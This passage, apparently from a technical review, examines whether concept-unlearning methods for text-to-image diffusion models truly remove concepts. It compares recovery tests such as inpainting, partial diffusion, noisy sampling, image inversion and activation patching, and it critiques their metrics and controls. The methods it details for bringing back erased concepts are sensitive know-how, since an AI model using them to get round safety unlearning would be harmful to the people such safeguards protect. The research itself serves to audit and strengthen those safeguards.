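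Unlearning the 63 variants of an object one after another worked better than unlearning them all at once. After one-by-one unlearning, none of the methods drew a teddy bear, but RECE and MACE still produced something like a couch when asked for one. If unlearning only blocked a list of phrases, both procedures would give the same result, so the edits must interact inside the network. However, every prompt in this comparison names the object. The couch-like shape that remains after 63 edits to its name is a good candidate for tests that use no words.

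## Giving the model part of the picture or a noisier path

Researchers can avoid the problems of prompt wording by giving the unlearned model part of a picture. If the visible part shows a spaniel's ears and body, a model that still links these features to the concept should draw a spaniel's face in the gap. The weights stay fixed, so the model can't learn anything new during the test.

Lu and colleagues ran two such tests on the same seven methods and thirteen concepts as their name-prompt test. In one, the unlearned model fills in the hidden centre of a finished picture, and in the other, it finishes a picture that the original model began. They also ran a test that supplies no picture but adds noise at every denoising step, so that generation can take paths it would normally miss.

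These are the detector rates for each test, along with a CLIP score for how well the filled-in region matches the concept's name:

| Method | Masked picture (%) | CLIP score inside the mask | Finished after 5 of 50 steps (%) | Finished after 10 of 50 steps (%) | Added noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.7 | 29.5 | 78.0 | 78.0 | – |
| UCE | 69.1 | 26.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 |
| ESD-x | 69.1 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 |
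| RECE | 68.2 | 26.3 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
| ESD-u | 68.5 | 23.9 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 |
| Task vector | 66.8 | 25.9 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| STEREO | 63.8 | 22.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7 | 24.8 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

All three tests keep the original prompt, which names the concept, but a clean test of the feature link needs an empty prompt. With ESD, a low rate may occur because the model steers away from the name, even if the feature link remains. The name can also raise the rate if it still has some effect. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a later benchmark that supplies noisy latents computed from existing pictures, includes a setting with an empty prompt, and concepts frequently return there too.

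### Filling in a masked region

In the masked test, the original model generated 512×512-pixel images, and a white 225×225-pixel box covered the centre of each. The unlearned model then filled in the box, using an inpainting pipeline that gave it the visible part of the image.

After unlearning, the classifier still found the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the completed pictures, compared with 77.7% for the original model. But the box covers only 19% of the picture, and the classifier received the whole image, so it could have recognised the concept from the part outside the box. Gradient ascent reached 61.7% even though Lu and colleagues describe it as producing little or no meaningful filling. Running the classifier on the pictures with the box left blank would show how much the visible part contributes. If it still found the concept in 60% of them, the filling could account for at most about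 nine percentage points of any unlearning method's result.

The score inside the mask is more informative because it excludes the part that the original model drew. It fell from 29.5 for the original model to between 22.7 and 26.9 after unlearning. CLIP scores have no natural zero, but the name-prompt test gives a rough baseline. Whole images from the unlearned models scored 19.6 to 24.3 in that test, where the classifier almost never found the concept. The score inside the mask was above the same model's baseline by 5.7 points for ESD-x and 4.5 for UCE, but only 0.5 for gradient ascent. Visible surroundings therefore seem to have helped ESD-x and UCE draw the concept, but barely helped gradient ascent.

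The differences between methods are less certain. ESD-u scored 0.9 points below gradient ascent, even though gradient ascent is described as one of the two methods that filled in almost nothing meaningful. The standard deviations, 2.4 to 3.3 points, are also as large as many of the differences.

A model unlearned with task vectors filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, although searches for text embeddings had rarely recovered its unlearned concepts. But styles are a weak case for this test, because the visible four-fifths of the painting already contains the brushstrokes and colours. A model could continue them into the hidden box without any concept of Van Gogh.

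With objects, the test can be more precise if the box covers one distinctive feature. Researchers could hide a horse's mane, leave the neck visible and use an empty prompt. A reference model trained on donkeys but not horses might fill in a short, upright mane. If the unlearned model drew a long, falling mane more often than the reference model did, the visible neck would still be causing it to draw a feature specific to horses.

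### Finishing a picture that the original model began

Sharma and colleagues used this test in 2024 and called it partial diffusion. The original model receives a prompt for the concept and runs the first share $\psi$ of the denoising steps. The unlearned model then runs the rest from the resulting latent. Lu and colleagues had the original model run the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, so $\psi$ was 0.1 or 0.2.

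At that stage the latent is still mostly noise, but it already carries information about the concept. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work that divides denoising into a phase that determines the content and a later one that improves the detail. If the original model's steps have already determined that the image will show a church, the unlearned model may only need to add the detail.

Given the latent after 10 steps, the UCE models finished the concept in 62.1% of pictures, about four-fifths of the original model's rate. This is unsurprising because UCE mapped the concept's name to an empty text in these experiments, so handing the latent to a UCE model should have much the same effect as deleting the original model's prompt after step 10. Researchers could check this by comparing the rates under the two conditions. If the rates matched, UCE would have left intact whatever ability the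 original model had to continue such a picture without text.

The two versions of ESD make a better comparison, because they share a training target and differ in which layers they change. After 10 steps by the original model, ESD-x finished the concept in 54.8% of pictures and ESD-u in 36.9%. General damage probably doesn't explain the gap, since the two drew unrelated concepts about equally well. ESD-u changes the layers through which parts of the picture affect one another, so the gap suggests that ESD-u weakened the feature link more than ESD-x did. Doubling the original model's steps also added only 4.4 points for ESD-u, compared with 17.0 for ESD-x. But the prompt still named the concept, so ESD-u might instead have steered away from it more strongly.

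STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% after 5 steps to 21.2% after 10. Its training defends only against text embeddings, which may explain why it was less effective once the picture showed more of the concept.

Gradient ascent stayed at 3.2% after 10 steps, the lowest rate of the seven. Its damage to unrelated concepts is too small to explain the low rate by itself. The model has either lost much of its ability to draw the concept or learned to move away from pictures that resemble it. Having a reference model complete the same half-finished pictures would help separate these explanations.

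### What a reference model would finish

Let $z^{(k)}$ be the latent after the original model's first $k$ steps, and $H$ the event that the concept appears in the finished picture. The useful quantity is the difference

$$E_k=P_{\text{unlearned}}\bigl(H\mid z^{(k)}\bigr)-P_{\text{reference}}\bigl(H\mid z^{(k)}\bigr),$$

with the same latents and an empty prompt for both models. If $E_k$ is clearly positive, the unlearned model probably retains something that the reference model never learned. A value near zero means that the half-finished picture and general drawing ability are enough to explain the result. A negative value means that the unlearned model fails on pictures that even the reference model can finish, which would point to damage or active steering.

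Studies of relearning already compare unlearned models with models that never saw the forgotten class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), which concerns image classifiers, subtracts the score of a matched model of this kind, because such a model may also learn the class easily from general visual knowledge. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones. The unlearned models recovered the forgotten class less than the retrained model did on handwritten digits, but more on the face dataset CelebA.

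Lu and colleagues did not include a reference model in the completion test, but Sharma and colleagues had tried one on a single flower. They fine-tuned two copies of Stable Diffusion on flower pictures, one with the desert rose and one without it. When the copy trained without desert roses took over from the other, it still produced a desert rose once $\psi$ reached about 0.55. With less help from the other copy, its pictures became more abstract.

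Completing a picture after more than half the steps is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept a concept. The shares of 0.1 and 0.2 in the later experiments are far below this threshold, which makes UCE's 62.1% look more like retained ability. But the threshold comes from example pictures of one flower, and other concepts may need less help. For example, a model might finish a golf ball from little more than a pale, round shape. The reference model was also imperfect, because Stable Diffusion had probably seen desert roses before the fine-tuning.

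### The two scores from 2024

Instead of a detector rate, Sharma and colleagues proposed two scores based on how closely the completed pictures resemble each model's own output. For the concept confidence score, they trained a classifier to tell the original model's pictures from the unlearned model's pictures. They then applied it to $N$ pictures $p_i$ that the unlearned model had completed:

$$\mathrm{CCS}_{\text{forget}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-P(\text{original}\mid p_i)\bigr).$$

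The concept retrieval score compares embeddings $f$ of the completed pictures with those of pictures $u_i$ that the unlearned model drew by itself:

$$\mathrm{CRS}_{\text{forget}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\bigl(\cos(f(p_i),f(u_i))\bigr).$$

As printed, the first formula gives a high value when the pictures look like the unlearned model's, which should count as success. The paper treats high values as failure, so its tables probably report the average of $P(\text{original}\mid p_i)$ instead. The second formula matches the paper's reading, in which higher is better, but the score can't exceed 0.5 because $\arctan(1)=\pi/4$. The version of this score for concepts that should survive is also reversed, since its formula falls as the pictures become more similar to the original model's, but the paper treats a high value as close similarity.

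Even with the signs corrected, the scores can conflict. After Concept Ablation, the *Star Wars* robot R2D2 had a confidence score of 0.98 and a retrieval score of 0.04, and the paper treats both as signs of very poor unlearning. Grumpy Cat, an internet-famous cat, scored 0.35 and 0.01. The confidence score suggests that the model unlearned Grumpy Cat far better than R2D2, while the retrieval score suggests the opposite. The retrieval score also depends on which network produces the embeddings. For a prompt asking for *Starry Night* after ESD, three networks gave scores of 0.03, 0.12 and 0.30.

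Neither score directly measures whether the concept is present. The half-finished picture carries the original model's composition and colours, so the classifier could label the result "original" even if it contained no R2D2. The formulas also average over pictures with different values of $\psi$, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.55 in these experiments. With 100 denoising steps, the smallest value is less than one step, while the desert-rose reference model succeeded at the largest. Detector rates are easier to interpret when measured at fixed numbers of steps, as in the later study.

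### Adding noise during sampling

The noise test by Lu and colleagues gives the model no visual features. It changes the DDIM sampler, which normally adds no randomness after the starting noise. A more general form of DDIM replaces some of the predicted noise with fresh noise $\epsilon$ at each step:

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta+\sigma_t\,\epsilon .$$

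The squares of the last two coefficients add up to $1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, so the total amount of noise stays on schedule. The test replaces $\sigma_t^2$ under the root with $\eta\sigma_t^2$, and $\sigma_t$ in the last term with $\eta\sigma_t$, for values of $\eta$ from 1.0 to 1.85. As long as the expression under the root stays positive, this raises the noise variance above the schedule by

$$\eta(\eta-1)\,\sigma_t^2 .$$

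The excess is zero at $\eta=1$ and about $1.57\,\sigma_t^2$ at $\eta=1.85$. The extra noise can push the picture off the path the unlearned model would otherwise follow, perhaps into a region where the model still draws the concept.

Each prompt gets 24 attempts, one for each combination of six values of $\eta$ and four slight rescalings of the noise. CLIP selects the image closest to the concept, and only that image goes to the classifier. The detector rate was 30.7% for ESD-x and 27.7% for ESD-u, but only 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO.

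Choosing the best of 24 images could explain much of the increase. If each attempt independently has a probability $p$ of showing the concept, at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{24}.$$

A 1.5% chance per image is enough to give about a 30% chance that the concept appears at least once in 24 attempts. ESD-x already produced the concept in 3.6% of ordinary images, so 24 ordinary attempts might do as well without any extra noise. They would help less if those images all came from a few prompts. The test therefore needs a control that generates 24 ordinary images per prompt from different starting noises and selects one in the same way.

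A comparison with standard random samplers also suggests that the extra noise is only part of the explanation. At $\eta=1$, with no more noise than the schedule allows, the detector rate was 20.6% for ESD-x, 13.8% for ESD-u and 18.3% for UCE. Adding noise beyond the schedule raised these rates by 10, 14 and 4 points, respectively. If the rates at $\eta=1$ come from single images, a model can pass or fail the ordinary name-prompt test depending on the sampler.

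The low rates for STEREO and gradient ascent show that picking the best of 24 doesn't automatically produce many false detections. But both methods also damage unrelated concepts, so they are poor substitutes for a reference model.

Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that random sampling gives an unlearned concept a nonzero probability of returning. The proof assumes that the model retains some trace of the concept, so it can't establish that a trace exists. A nonzero probability is also a very weak result, since Gaussian noise can in principle produce any latent, even in a reference model. The measured rates are more informative than the proof.

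The published version of the study adds a test in which a small classifier steers generation. Lu and colleagues trained the classifier on latents to estimate whether a partly denoised picture contains the concept, then moved the latent at each step in the direction that raised this estimate. The concept became more recognisable even in models that had resisted other tests. However, the classifier learned the concept from examples, so it may supply some features that the unlearned model lacks. Steering a reference model with the same classifier would show how much of the concept the classifier can supply.

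## Image inversion and the untrained-network control

In image inversion, researchers trace a complete picture of the concept back through the unlearned model to a starting noise, then use the same model to generate an image from that noise. The prompt stays empty throughout, so the result can't depend on the concept's name. The concept counts as recovered if a classifier detects it in the new image. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) also proposes inversion as a tool for analysing what unlearned models retain.

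Xiang and colleagues introduced a version called TINA in March 2026 and described a successful reconstruction as "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists. In their August 2026 paper on its successor, TINA+, they reported that an untrained network with random weights usually passes the same test.

### Tracing a picture back to noise

Because DDIM sampling is deterministic, each step can in principle run in reverse. Let $s_t=\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$ be the ratio of noise to signal at step $t$. Rearranging the sampling step then gives

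$$\frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}=\frac{z_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}+(s_t-s_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t).$$

The formula is supposed to produce $z_t$, but $z_t$ appears on both sides because the network needs it to predict the noise. Ordinary inversion avoids this by using the network's prediction for the previous latent, $\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t-1)$. Neighbouring latents are similar, so each step adds only a small error, but the errors build up and the path drifts.

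Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, found that the error in smooth areas such as sky arises mostly in the first 10% of the inversion steps. The resulting noise varies too little in those areas. In Stable Diffusion XL, its standard deviation was 0.87 in smooth areas and 0.96 elsewhere, compared with 1 for true noise. The noise also still shows the rough outline of the picture, so it can contain part of what the model is supposed to reconstruct.

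TINA reduces the drift by solving the circular equation numerically. It starts from the ordinary estimate of $z_t$ and adjusts it until the two sides nearly agree. Across five models that had unlearned tench, a kind of fish, TINA recovered the concept in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 24% to 34% for EasyInv, a general-purpose inversion method. A low recovery rate can therefore result from inaccurate inversion rather than from the concept's removal.

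### What an untrained network reconstructs

For the control, Xiang and colleagues replaced the denoising network with a randomly initialised one and inverted 50 pictures per concept. These are the detector rates:

| Inversion method | Van Gogh's style (%) | A celebrity's likeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion | 48 | 86 |
| TINA | 60 | 88 |
| TINA with a noised start | 28 | 60 |
| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

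The network is untrained and contains no learned information about either concept, so every recovery in this table is a false positive. TINA, the more accurate method, produced more false positives than ordinary inversion. In the earlier paper, TINA recovered Van Gogh's style from a model unlearned with STEREO in 44% of cases, a lower rate than on the untrained network.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a network always predicts zero noise. Each inversion step then only shrinks the latent, and the final "noise" is a faint copy of the picture:

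$$z_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\;z_0 .$$

If a network predicts zero noise, inversion only shrinks the image's latent, and generation reverses the shrinking exactly. The network contributes nothing, because the starting latent already contains the whole image. The decoder, which unlearning leaves unchanged, then turns the restored latent into a normal picture. An untrained network doesn't predict exactly zero, but if its predictions barely depend on its input, the effect would be much the same.

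### The energy score

In this example the latent gets smaller at every step, whereas adding real noise would normally make it larger. TINA+ uses this difference to detect false paths. It measures the energy of a latent, $\|z_t\|_2^2$, which is the sum of its squared entries. If $D$ is the number of entries, ordinary noising of the picture $z_0$ gives an energy with mean and variance

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|_2^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D,$$

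$$v_t=2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2D+4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\|z_0\|_2^2 .$$

The energy score is the number of standard deviations between the observed energy and this mean:

$$r_t=\frac{\|z_t\|_2^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} .$$

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has latents with $D=4\times64\times64=16{,}384$ entries. If a picture's latent has an energy of 12,000, the expected energy at the step where $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ is $6{,}000+8{,}192=14{,}192$, with a standard deviation of about 142. A path with an energy of 13,500 at that step scores about −4.9, a moderate shortfall. The network that always predicts zero has halved the latent's energy to 6,000, so its path scores about −58.

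TINA+ adds a penalty to the optimisation when the score falls too far below zero. It does not penalise excess energy or small shortfalls, because inversion paths through a properly trained model also deviate somewhat from the mean. On the untrained network, the penalty forces the search away from the shrinking path, and the reconstructions fail.

TINA+ also skips the unreliable first steps by mixing fresh noise into the picture and starting the inversion from there, much as Staniszewski and colleagues had proposed. This change alone lowered the false-positive rates to 28% and 60%, probably because the network has to remove the added noise when it generates the image, which an untrained network can't do.

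The score depends only on the size of the latent, so a copy of the picture scaled to the expected energy would score exactly zero even though it contains no noise. Xiang and colleagues chose the penalty after seeing how paths through the untrained network fail. The fall to 0% shows that the penalty stops this kind of false path, but other kinds may remain.

### Results on unlearned models

Xiang and colleagues then applied TINA+ to models that had unlearned one of four objects with one of eight methods. The table also shows the rates for Forget-Me-Not and STEREO separately, and the average for the most successful of five methods that search for prompts:

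| Object | TINA+, average of eight methods (%) | Forget-Me-Not (%) | STEREO (%) | Best prompt search, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 89.5 | 92 | 78 | 49.8 |
| Parachute | 88.5 | 94 | 80 | 56.8 |
| Garbage truck | 79.3 | 90 | 66 | 39.3 |
| Tench | 75.0 | 82 | 66 | 32.3 |

For Van Gogh's style, the average over a slightly different set of eight methods was 66.8%. The test also worked on PixArt, which uses a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net. After the model unlearned parachutes with ESD, prompts that named them produced none, but TINA+ recovered them from 42 of 50 pictures (84%).

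The false paths found in the untrained network probably don't explain these results. If they did, the energy penalty should have lowered the rates on unlearned models too. For Van Gogh's style, the rate on the untrained network fell from 60% with TINA to 0% with TINA+, but the average over the same eight methods fell only from 69.5% to 66.8%. For tench, the average over the five methods that both papers tested was 72% with both TINA and TINA+.

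Xiang and colleagues ran the untrained control only on a U-Net, and only for Van Gogh's style and the celebrity, so the objects and the transformer have no such control. They also report no detector rate for the original model, so it is unclear how much unlearning changed the result. Forget-Me-Not may serve as a rough substitute for the original model, because in the EMMA benchmark it barely suppressed objects even when the prompt named them. Its average detector rate over the four objects is 89.5%, compared with 72.5% for STEREO and 78% to 86.5% for the other six methods. Either most of these methods leave the concept almost untouched, or the test is barely sensitive to what they change.

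The activations don't settle the question either. Xiang and colleagues plotted the activations that the four objects' starting noises produced in the middle of the network after ESD. The noises showed little grouping by concept, but the activations formed a separate cluster for each. Xiang and colleagues interpret this as consistent with the models still representing the concepts. But each object had its own ESD model, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the four networks. Any four groups of dissimilar pictures might also form clusters, whether or not the model had learned the concepts.

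TINA failed to recover Van Gogh's style after STEREO was applied. It reproduced the picture's layout, but not the brushwork or bold colours. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO's training may have disturbed the model's internal representation of the style. But STEREO also harms unrelated concepts, so the cause could instead be general damage to the model. Inverting pictures in other painters' styles through the same model would help distinguish the two explanations.

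### A trained model that never saw the concept

An untrained network is a weak control because it can't denoise anything. A better one is a working model that has learned other pictures but not the concept, and an earlier experiment outside unlearning research comes close to this. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, took a model trained only on dog faces and used it to invert and reconstruct other kinds of pictures. The average error per pixel was:

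| Pictures | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Dog faces (the training domain) | 0.073 |
| Human faces | 0.073 |
| Churches | 0.074 |
| Bedrooms | 0.072 |
| Galaxies | 0.067 |

The model reconstructed churches about as accurately as dogs, although its training data contained no churches. When it started from random noise, it generated only dogs. Reconstructing a picture is therefore much easier than generating a new example of what the picture shows.

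The energy score would probably not have flagged these reconstructions. Zhu and colleagues measured the distances between pairs of inverted noises, which depend mainly on the size of the noises. The average distance was 607 for dogs and between 609 and 612 for the unseen kinds of pictures, so the noises were nearly the same size. But their directions differed, and a linear classifier could tell the noises of unseen pictures from those of dogs with at least 97% accuracy.

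This model was smaller and worked directly on pixels, and the experiment measured pixel errors instead of detector rates, so the numbers don't carry over directly to Stable Diffusion. Still, they undermine the claim that a model must have retained a concept if it can reconstruct a picture of it. The supplied picture already shows every feature of the concept, so a model that has unlearned horses doesn't need to infer hooves from a mane. Inversion could succeed whether unlearning broke only the link to the concept's name or also stopped the features from combining. It would reliably fail only if the model had lost much of its general ability to process pictures.

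Zhu and colleagues also found that when they added randomness during generation, an inverted human face gradually turned into something more like a dog. The model could reproduce an unfamiliar picture by following an exact path, but small disturbances moved the result towards what it had learned. This suggests a more informative test, in which researchers invert a picture of a church in the original model, an unlearned model and a reference model, then add randomness as each model regenerates it. If the church stayed recognisable under more randomness in the unlearned model than in the reference model, the unlearned model would probably still contain something specific to churches.

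Xiang and colleagues used target pictures generated by the original Stable Diffusion. Unlearned models share most of their weights with the original, so they may reconstruct these pictures more easily than photographs or real paintings.

### How likely is the starting noise?

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues had earlier proposed a stricter criterion than reconstruction alone in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024). They proposed that a model that has forgotten churches should have no starting noise that is both reasonably likely and able to produce a good picture of a church. They tested nine unlearning methods, using a different inversion method and the pictures' captions instead of an empty prompt.

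For Gaussian noise, the negative log-likelihood is

$$-\log p(z_T)=\tfrac12\|z_T\|_2^2+\tfrac D2\log 2\pi ,$$

which depends only on the energy that TINA+ measures. The most likely single starting point is a latent made up entirely of zeros, and it produces poor pictures. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore don't use the likelihood directly. They measure how far the likelihoods of the concept's starting noises lie from those of real random noise, then divide by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A value near 1 means that pictures of the concept have starting noises about as typical as those of ordinary photographs. Successful unlearning should give a much higher value.

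For churches, the value ranged from 1.78 to 2.17 across seven unlearned models, compared with 2.06 for the original. A classifier found a church in 96% of the reconstructions from each of these models and the original. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the unlearned models retain the concept. For Van Gogh's style, the detection rate was 88% for the original and all six unlearned models. These similar results could mean that unlearning left the concept intact, but the dog-face experiment suggests that a model without the concept might score about the same.

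Rusanovsky and colleagues found a warning sign of this themselves. They cut a picture of a church into patches, shuffled them and inverted the result through a model that had unlearned churches. After they put the reconstructed patches back in order, the image's CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original picture's. They point out that the shuffled picture had less likely starting noise and a much poorer reconstruction, so the measures do distinguish it from a normal picture. They report a negative log-likelihood for the starting noise about seven standard deviations above that of typical noise. The penalty in TINA+ would not apply to such a deviation, because it only penalizes low energy.

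They also showed that one picture can have many starting noises. Using ten unrelated photographs, they found ten clearly different noises from which an unlearned model reconstructed roughly the same picture. Blocking one of these noises would still leave others that produce the picture. But if a suitable noise is so easy to find, its existence is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

### Searching for any picture of the concept

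Least-action auditing tests whether the model can produce a new example of the concept without being given a picture to reproduce. In *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, Zhu (2026) leaves the model's weights fixed and adds a small push to each denoising step. An optimiser looks for the gentlest series of pushes that makes two image-recognition models, CLIP and DINOv2, both detect the concept in the finished picture. If the concept is a church, for example, a picture of any church counts.

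The total effort, called the action, has a precise meaning in theory. Let $P(E)$ be the probability that the model draws the concept without any pushes $u$. Then

$$-\log P(E)=\min_u\;\mathbb E\left[\tfrac12\int_0^T\|u_\tau\|^2\,d\tau\right],$$

where the minimum covers all pushes that make the concept certain to appear. If the model draws a church once in a thousand attempts, making a church certain costs at least $\ln 1000\approx6.9$. The rarer the concept, the higher the cost.

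In practice, the optimiser finds only an approximate minimum. Zhu compared its estimates with the detector rates in 1,500 ordinary images per model, using other classifiers than those in the search. The results for three objects were:

| Object | UCE: action | UCE: detector rate (%) | RECE: action | RECE: detector rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 75.9 | 85.9 | 279.4 | 7.0 |
| Garbage truck | 90.0 | 76.7 | 268.7 | 1.3 |
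| Parachute | 156.3 | 21.4 | 283.8 | 1.3 |

The order is right, but the numbers can't be read as probabilities. An action of 75.9 would mean that UCE's model draws a church about once in $10^{33}$ attempts, but it actually draws one in most attempts. More computation lowered some estimates by 40% to 50%. Zhu therefore relies only on rankings, and notes that a high action doesn't prove that a concept was removed, although a low one shows that it is easy to recover.

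Across 18 combinations of concept and method, the rank correlation between action and detector rate was −0.76. In all 18 comparisons between two methods that unlearned the same concept, the method with the higher action had the lower detector rate. Eleven of those comparisons involve SLD, which only steers generation and barely suppressed the concepts, so their order was easy to predict. The other seven compare methods that edit the weights.

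General damage to the model could also raise the action. Zhu checked this with unrelated prompts and found that images from ESD and UCE matched the prompts almost as well as the original model's images did. But a much simpler measure, the size of the change to the cross-attention weights, ranked the methods nearly as well, with 18 of 19 comparisons correct. The action may therefore partly reflect how strongly a method edited the model. Unlike the simpler measure, the action doesn't require the original weights and works for methods that don't change the weights.

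The main limitation for the feature link is that Zhu's search keeps the concept's name in the prompt, as do the 1,500 test images. The action therefore predicts the result of an ordinary name-prompt test, and steering away from the name could raise the action. An empty prompt would remove this influence, but the action would then be high even for the original model, which rarely draws a church unprompted. It would be more informative to compare the unlearned model with a reference model under the same empty prompt. If the unlearned model needed clearly less effort to draw a church, it would probably have kept part of what it learned about churches.

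## Tracing and swapping internal activations

Activation patching changes activations inside the network, whereas Zhu's search alters the partly generated image from outside it. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy one layer's activations from one run into the other, and observe how the image changes. In the causal diagram, this is the most direct way to set the concept state without using the concept's name.

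### Two directions

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure as three runs. In the clean run, researchers use a prompt such as "a horse in a field" and save the activations. In the corrupted run, they remove the key information by changing the prompt to "an animal in a field" or adding noise to the embedding of "horse". The patched run repeats the corrupted run but replaces one component's activations with those saved from the clean run. If the horse comes back, that component's clean state was sufficient to produce it under those conditions.

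The procedure also works in reverse. Researchers insert a corrupted activation into the clean run, and if the horse disappears, the clean activation was necessary. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested both directions in a vision transformer trained to count objects. Copying one object's middle-layer activation from a picture with two objects into a run with one object changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the opposite copy changed it from 2 to 1.

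Both directions estimate an indirect effect, the part of the prompt's effect on the picture that passes through the chosen component. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one, and $Y(a',M(a))$ the detector rate when the model receives the corrupted prompt but component $M$ has its clean activations. In an invented example, $M$ is one self-attention layer of an original model, and the detector rates are:

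| Prompt | Source of the layer's activations | Horse detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "horse" | "horse" run | 90 |
| "animal" | "animal" run | 6 |
| "animal" | "horse" run | 30 |
| "horse" | "animal" run | 40 |

Restoring the layer raises the rate from 6% to 30%, an effect of 24 points. Corrupting it lowers the rate from 90% to 40%, an effect of 50 points. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two directions measure different quantities, which they call the pure and the natural indirect effect. The gap between them is an interaction:

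$$\mathrm{INT}=Y(a)-Y(a',M(a))-Y(a,M(a'))+Y(a') .$$

In this example, $90-30-40+6=26$ points of the effect appear only when the layer and the rest of the network both carry information about a horse. The same layer could look twice as important in a study reporting only one direction as in a study reporting only the other.

### Where original models respond to a concept

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied this method to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They added Gaussian noise to the embedding of the key word, such as an artist's name, and then restored the original activations of one layer at a time, at every denoising step. They counted a layer as causal if the CLIP similarity between the restored image and the original caption passed a threshold they had set from human ratings.

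In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer passed the tracing test, at the last word of the concept's name. Editing that layer removed styles and objects in under a second, while the same edit in the other eleven layers had little effect. The edit doesn't change the denoising network, so any links there between visual features, such as a mane and hooves, remain intact.

Causal layers were scattered across the denoising network itself, with more of them in the half that builds the picture back up to full resolution. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. Most cross-attention layers, where the text enters, were not causal by this test.

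Basu and colleagues interpret the scattered layers as places that store knowledge, but at every step a self-attention layer's clean activations also reflect the clean run's partly generated picture. Copying them into the corrupted run may therefore supply visible parts of the horse, much as the completion test does, and layers near the output would do this most effectively. When the researchers added noise to the entire text embedding, restoring certain layers still produced something close to the original picture. So activations can produce a concept in the original model without usable text, as we would expect if a feature link exists. The experiment doesn't show whether the network completed the concept from part of it or received most of the picture.

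A follow-up, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), found the text encoder's single causal layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in Stable Diffusion XL or DeepFloyd, which use other text encoders. It proposed a different test, LocoGen, which gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a version of the prompt without the concept and leaves the prompt intact for the rest. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two neighbouring layers were enough to control an attribute, starting at layer 6 for objects and layer 8 for style. In Stable Diffusion XL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers controlled style and five controlled objects. In DeepFloyd, the location varied by prompt.

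Cross-attention had little effect in the 2023 test and a decisive effect in LocoGen's 2024 test, but the results are compatible because a layer can be necessary without being sufficient. The 2023 test restored a single layer while the rest of the network still received a corrupted word, so it tested whether that layer was sufficient. LocoGen withheld the word from a few layers while the others received it, so it tested whether those layers were necessary.

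Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, extended the necessity test to three newer models: PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. They first ranked each model's blocks by how much the concept's words added to the image activations through attention. They then gave the highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt (for example, "a character" instead of "the Batman") and checked whether the concept disappeared. This check is important because a large activation may not carry the concept. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in one block of another image model, the few dozen image positions with the largest activations had no bearing on attributes such as hair curliness.

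The number of blocks needed to suppress a concept varied. In FLUX, withholding the name from the top blocks suppressed copyrighted characters and landmarks much more than animals. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, four were enough to remove about 80% of artists' styles, but Picasso's typically took six to eight and Van Gogh's about twelve. These counts depend on the threshold for calling a style gone. With six blocks, the average style-similarity score fell only from 0.848 to 0.778. An exhaustive search over neighbouring blocks reached 0.767, only slightly lower, so the block ranking seems sound.

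Zarei and colleagues then unlearned 30 styles by fine-tuning five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks. This suppressed the styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model and did less damage to other concepts. The other blocks kept their original weights and anything those weights encoded about brushwork. Suppressing a style by changing a few blocks doesn't show that it was stored only there, because transformers can represent the same information in many components at once (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

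### How widely an unlearning edit spreads

SELECT uses a related kind of tracing on unlearned models, but it swaps weights instead of activations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SELECT*, unlearned a concept with SPEED and kept the result if a classifier recognised the concept in under 3% of images. They then took the original model and replaced one of its 16 cross-attention layers with the unlearned version, trying each layer in turn. If $R_c(M_u)$ is the model's response to concept $c$ after swapping layer $u$, that layer's share of the total effect is

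$$p_c(u)=\frac{\max\bigl(R_c(M_{\text{ori}})-R_c(M_u),\,0\bigr)}{\sum_v\max\bigl(R_c(M_{\text{ori}})-R_c(M_v),\,0\bigr)} .$$

The dispersion score turns these shares into a single number:

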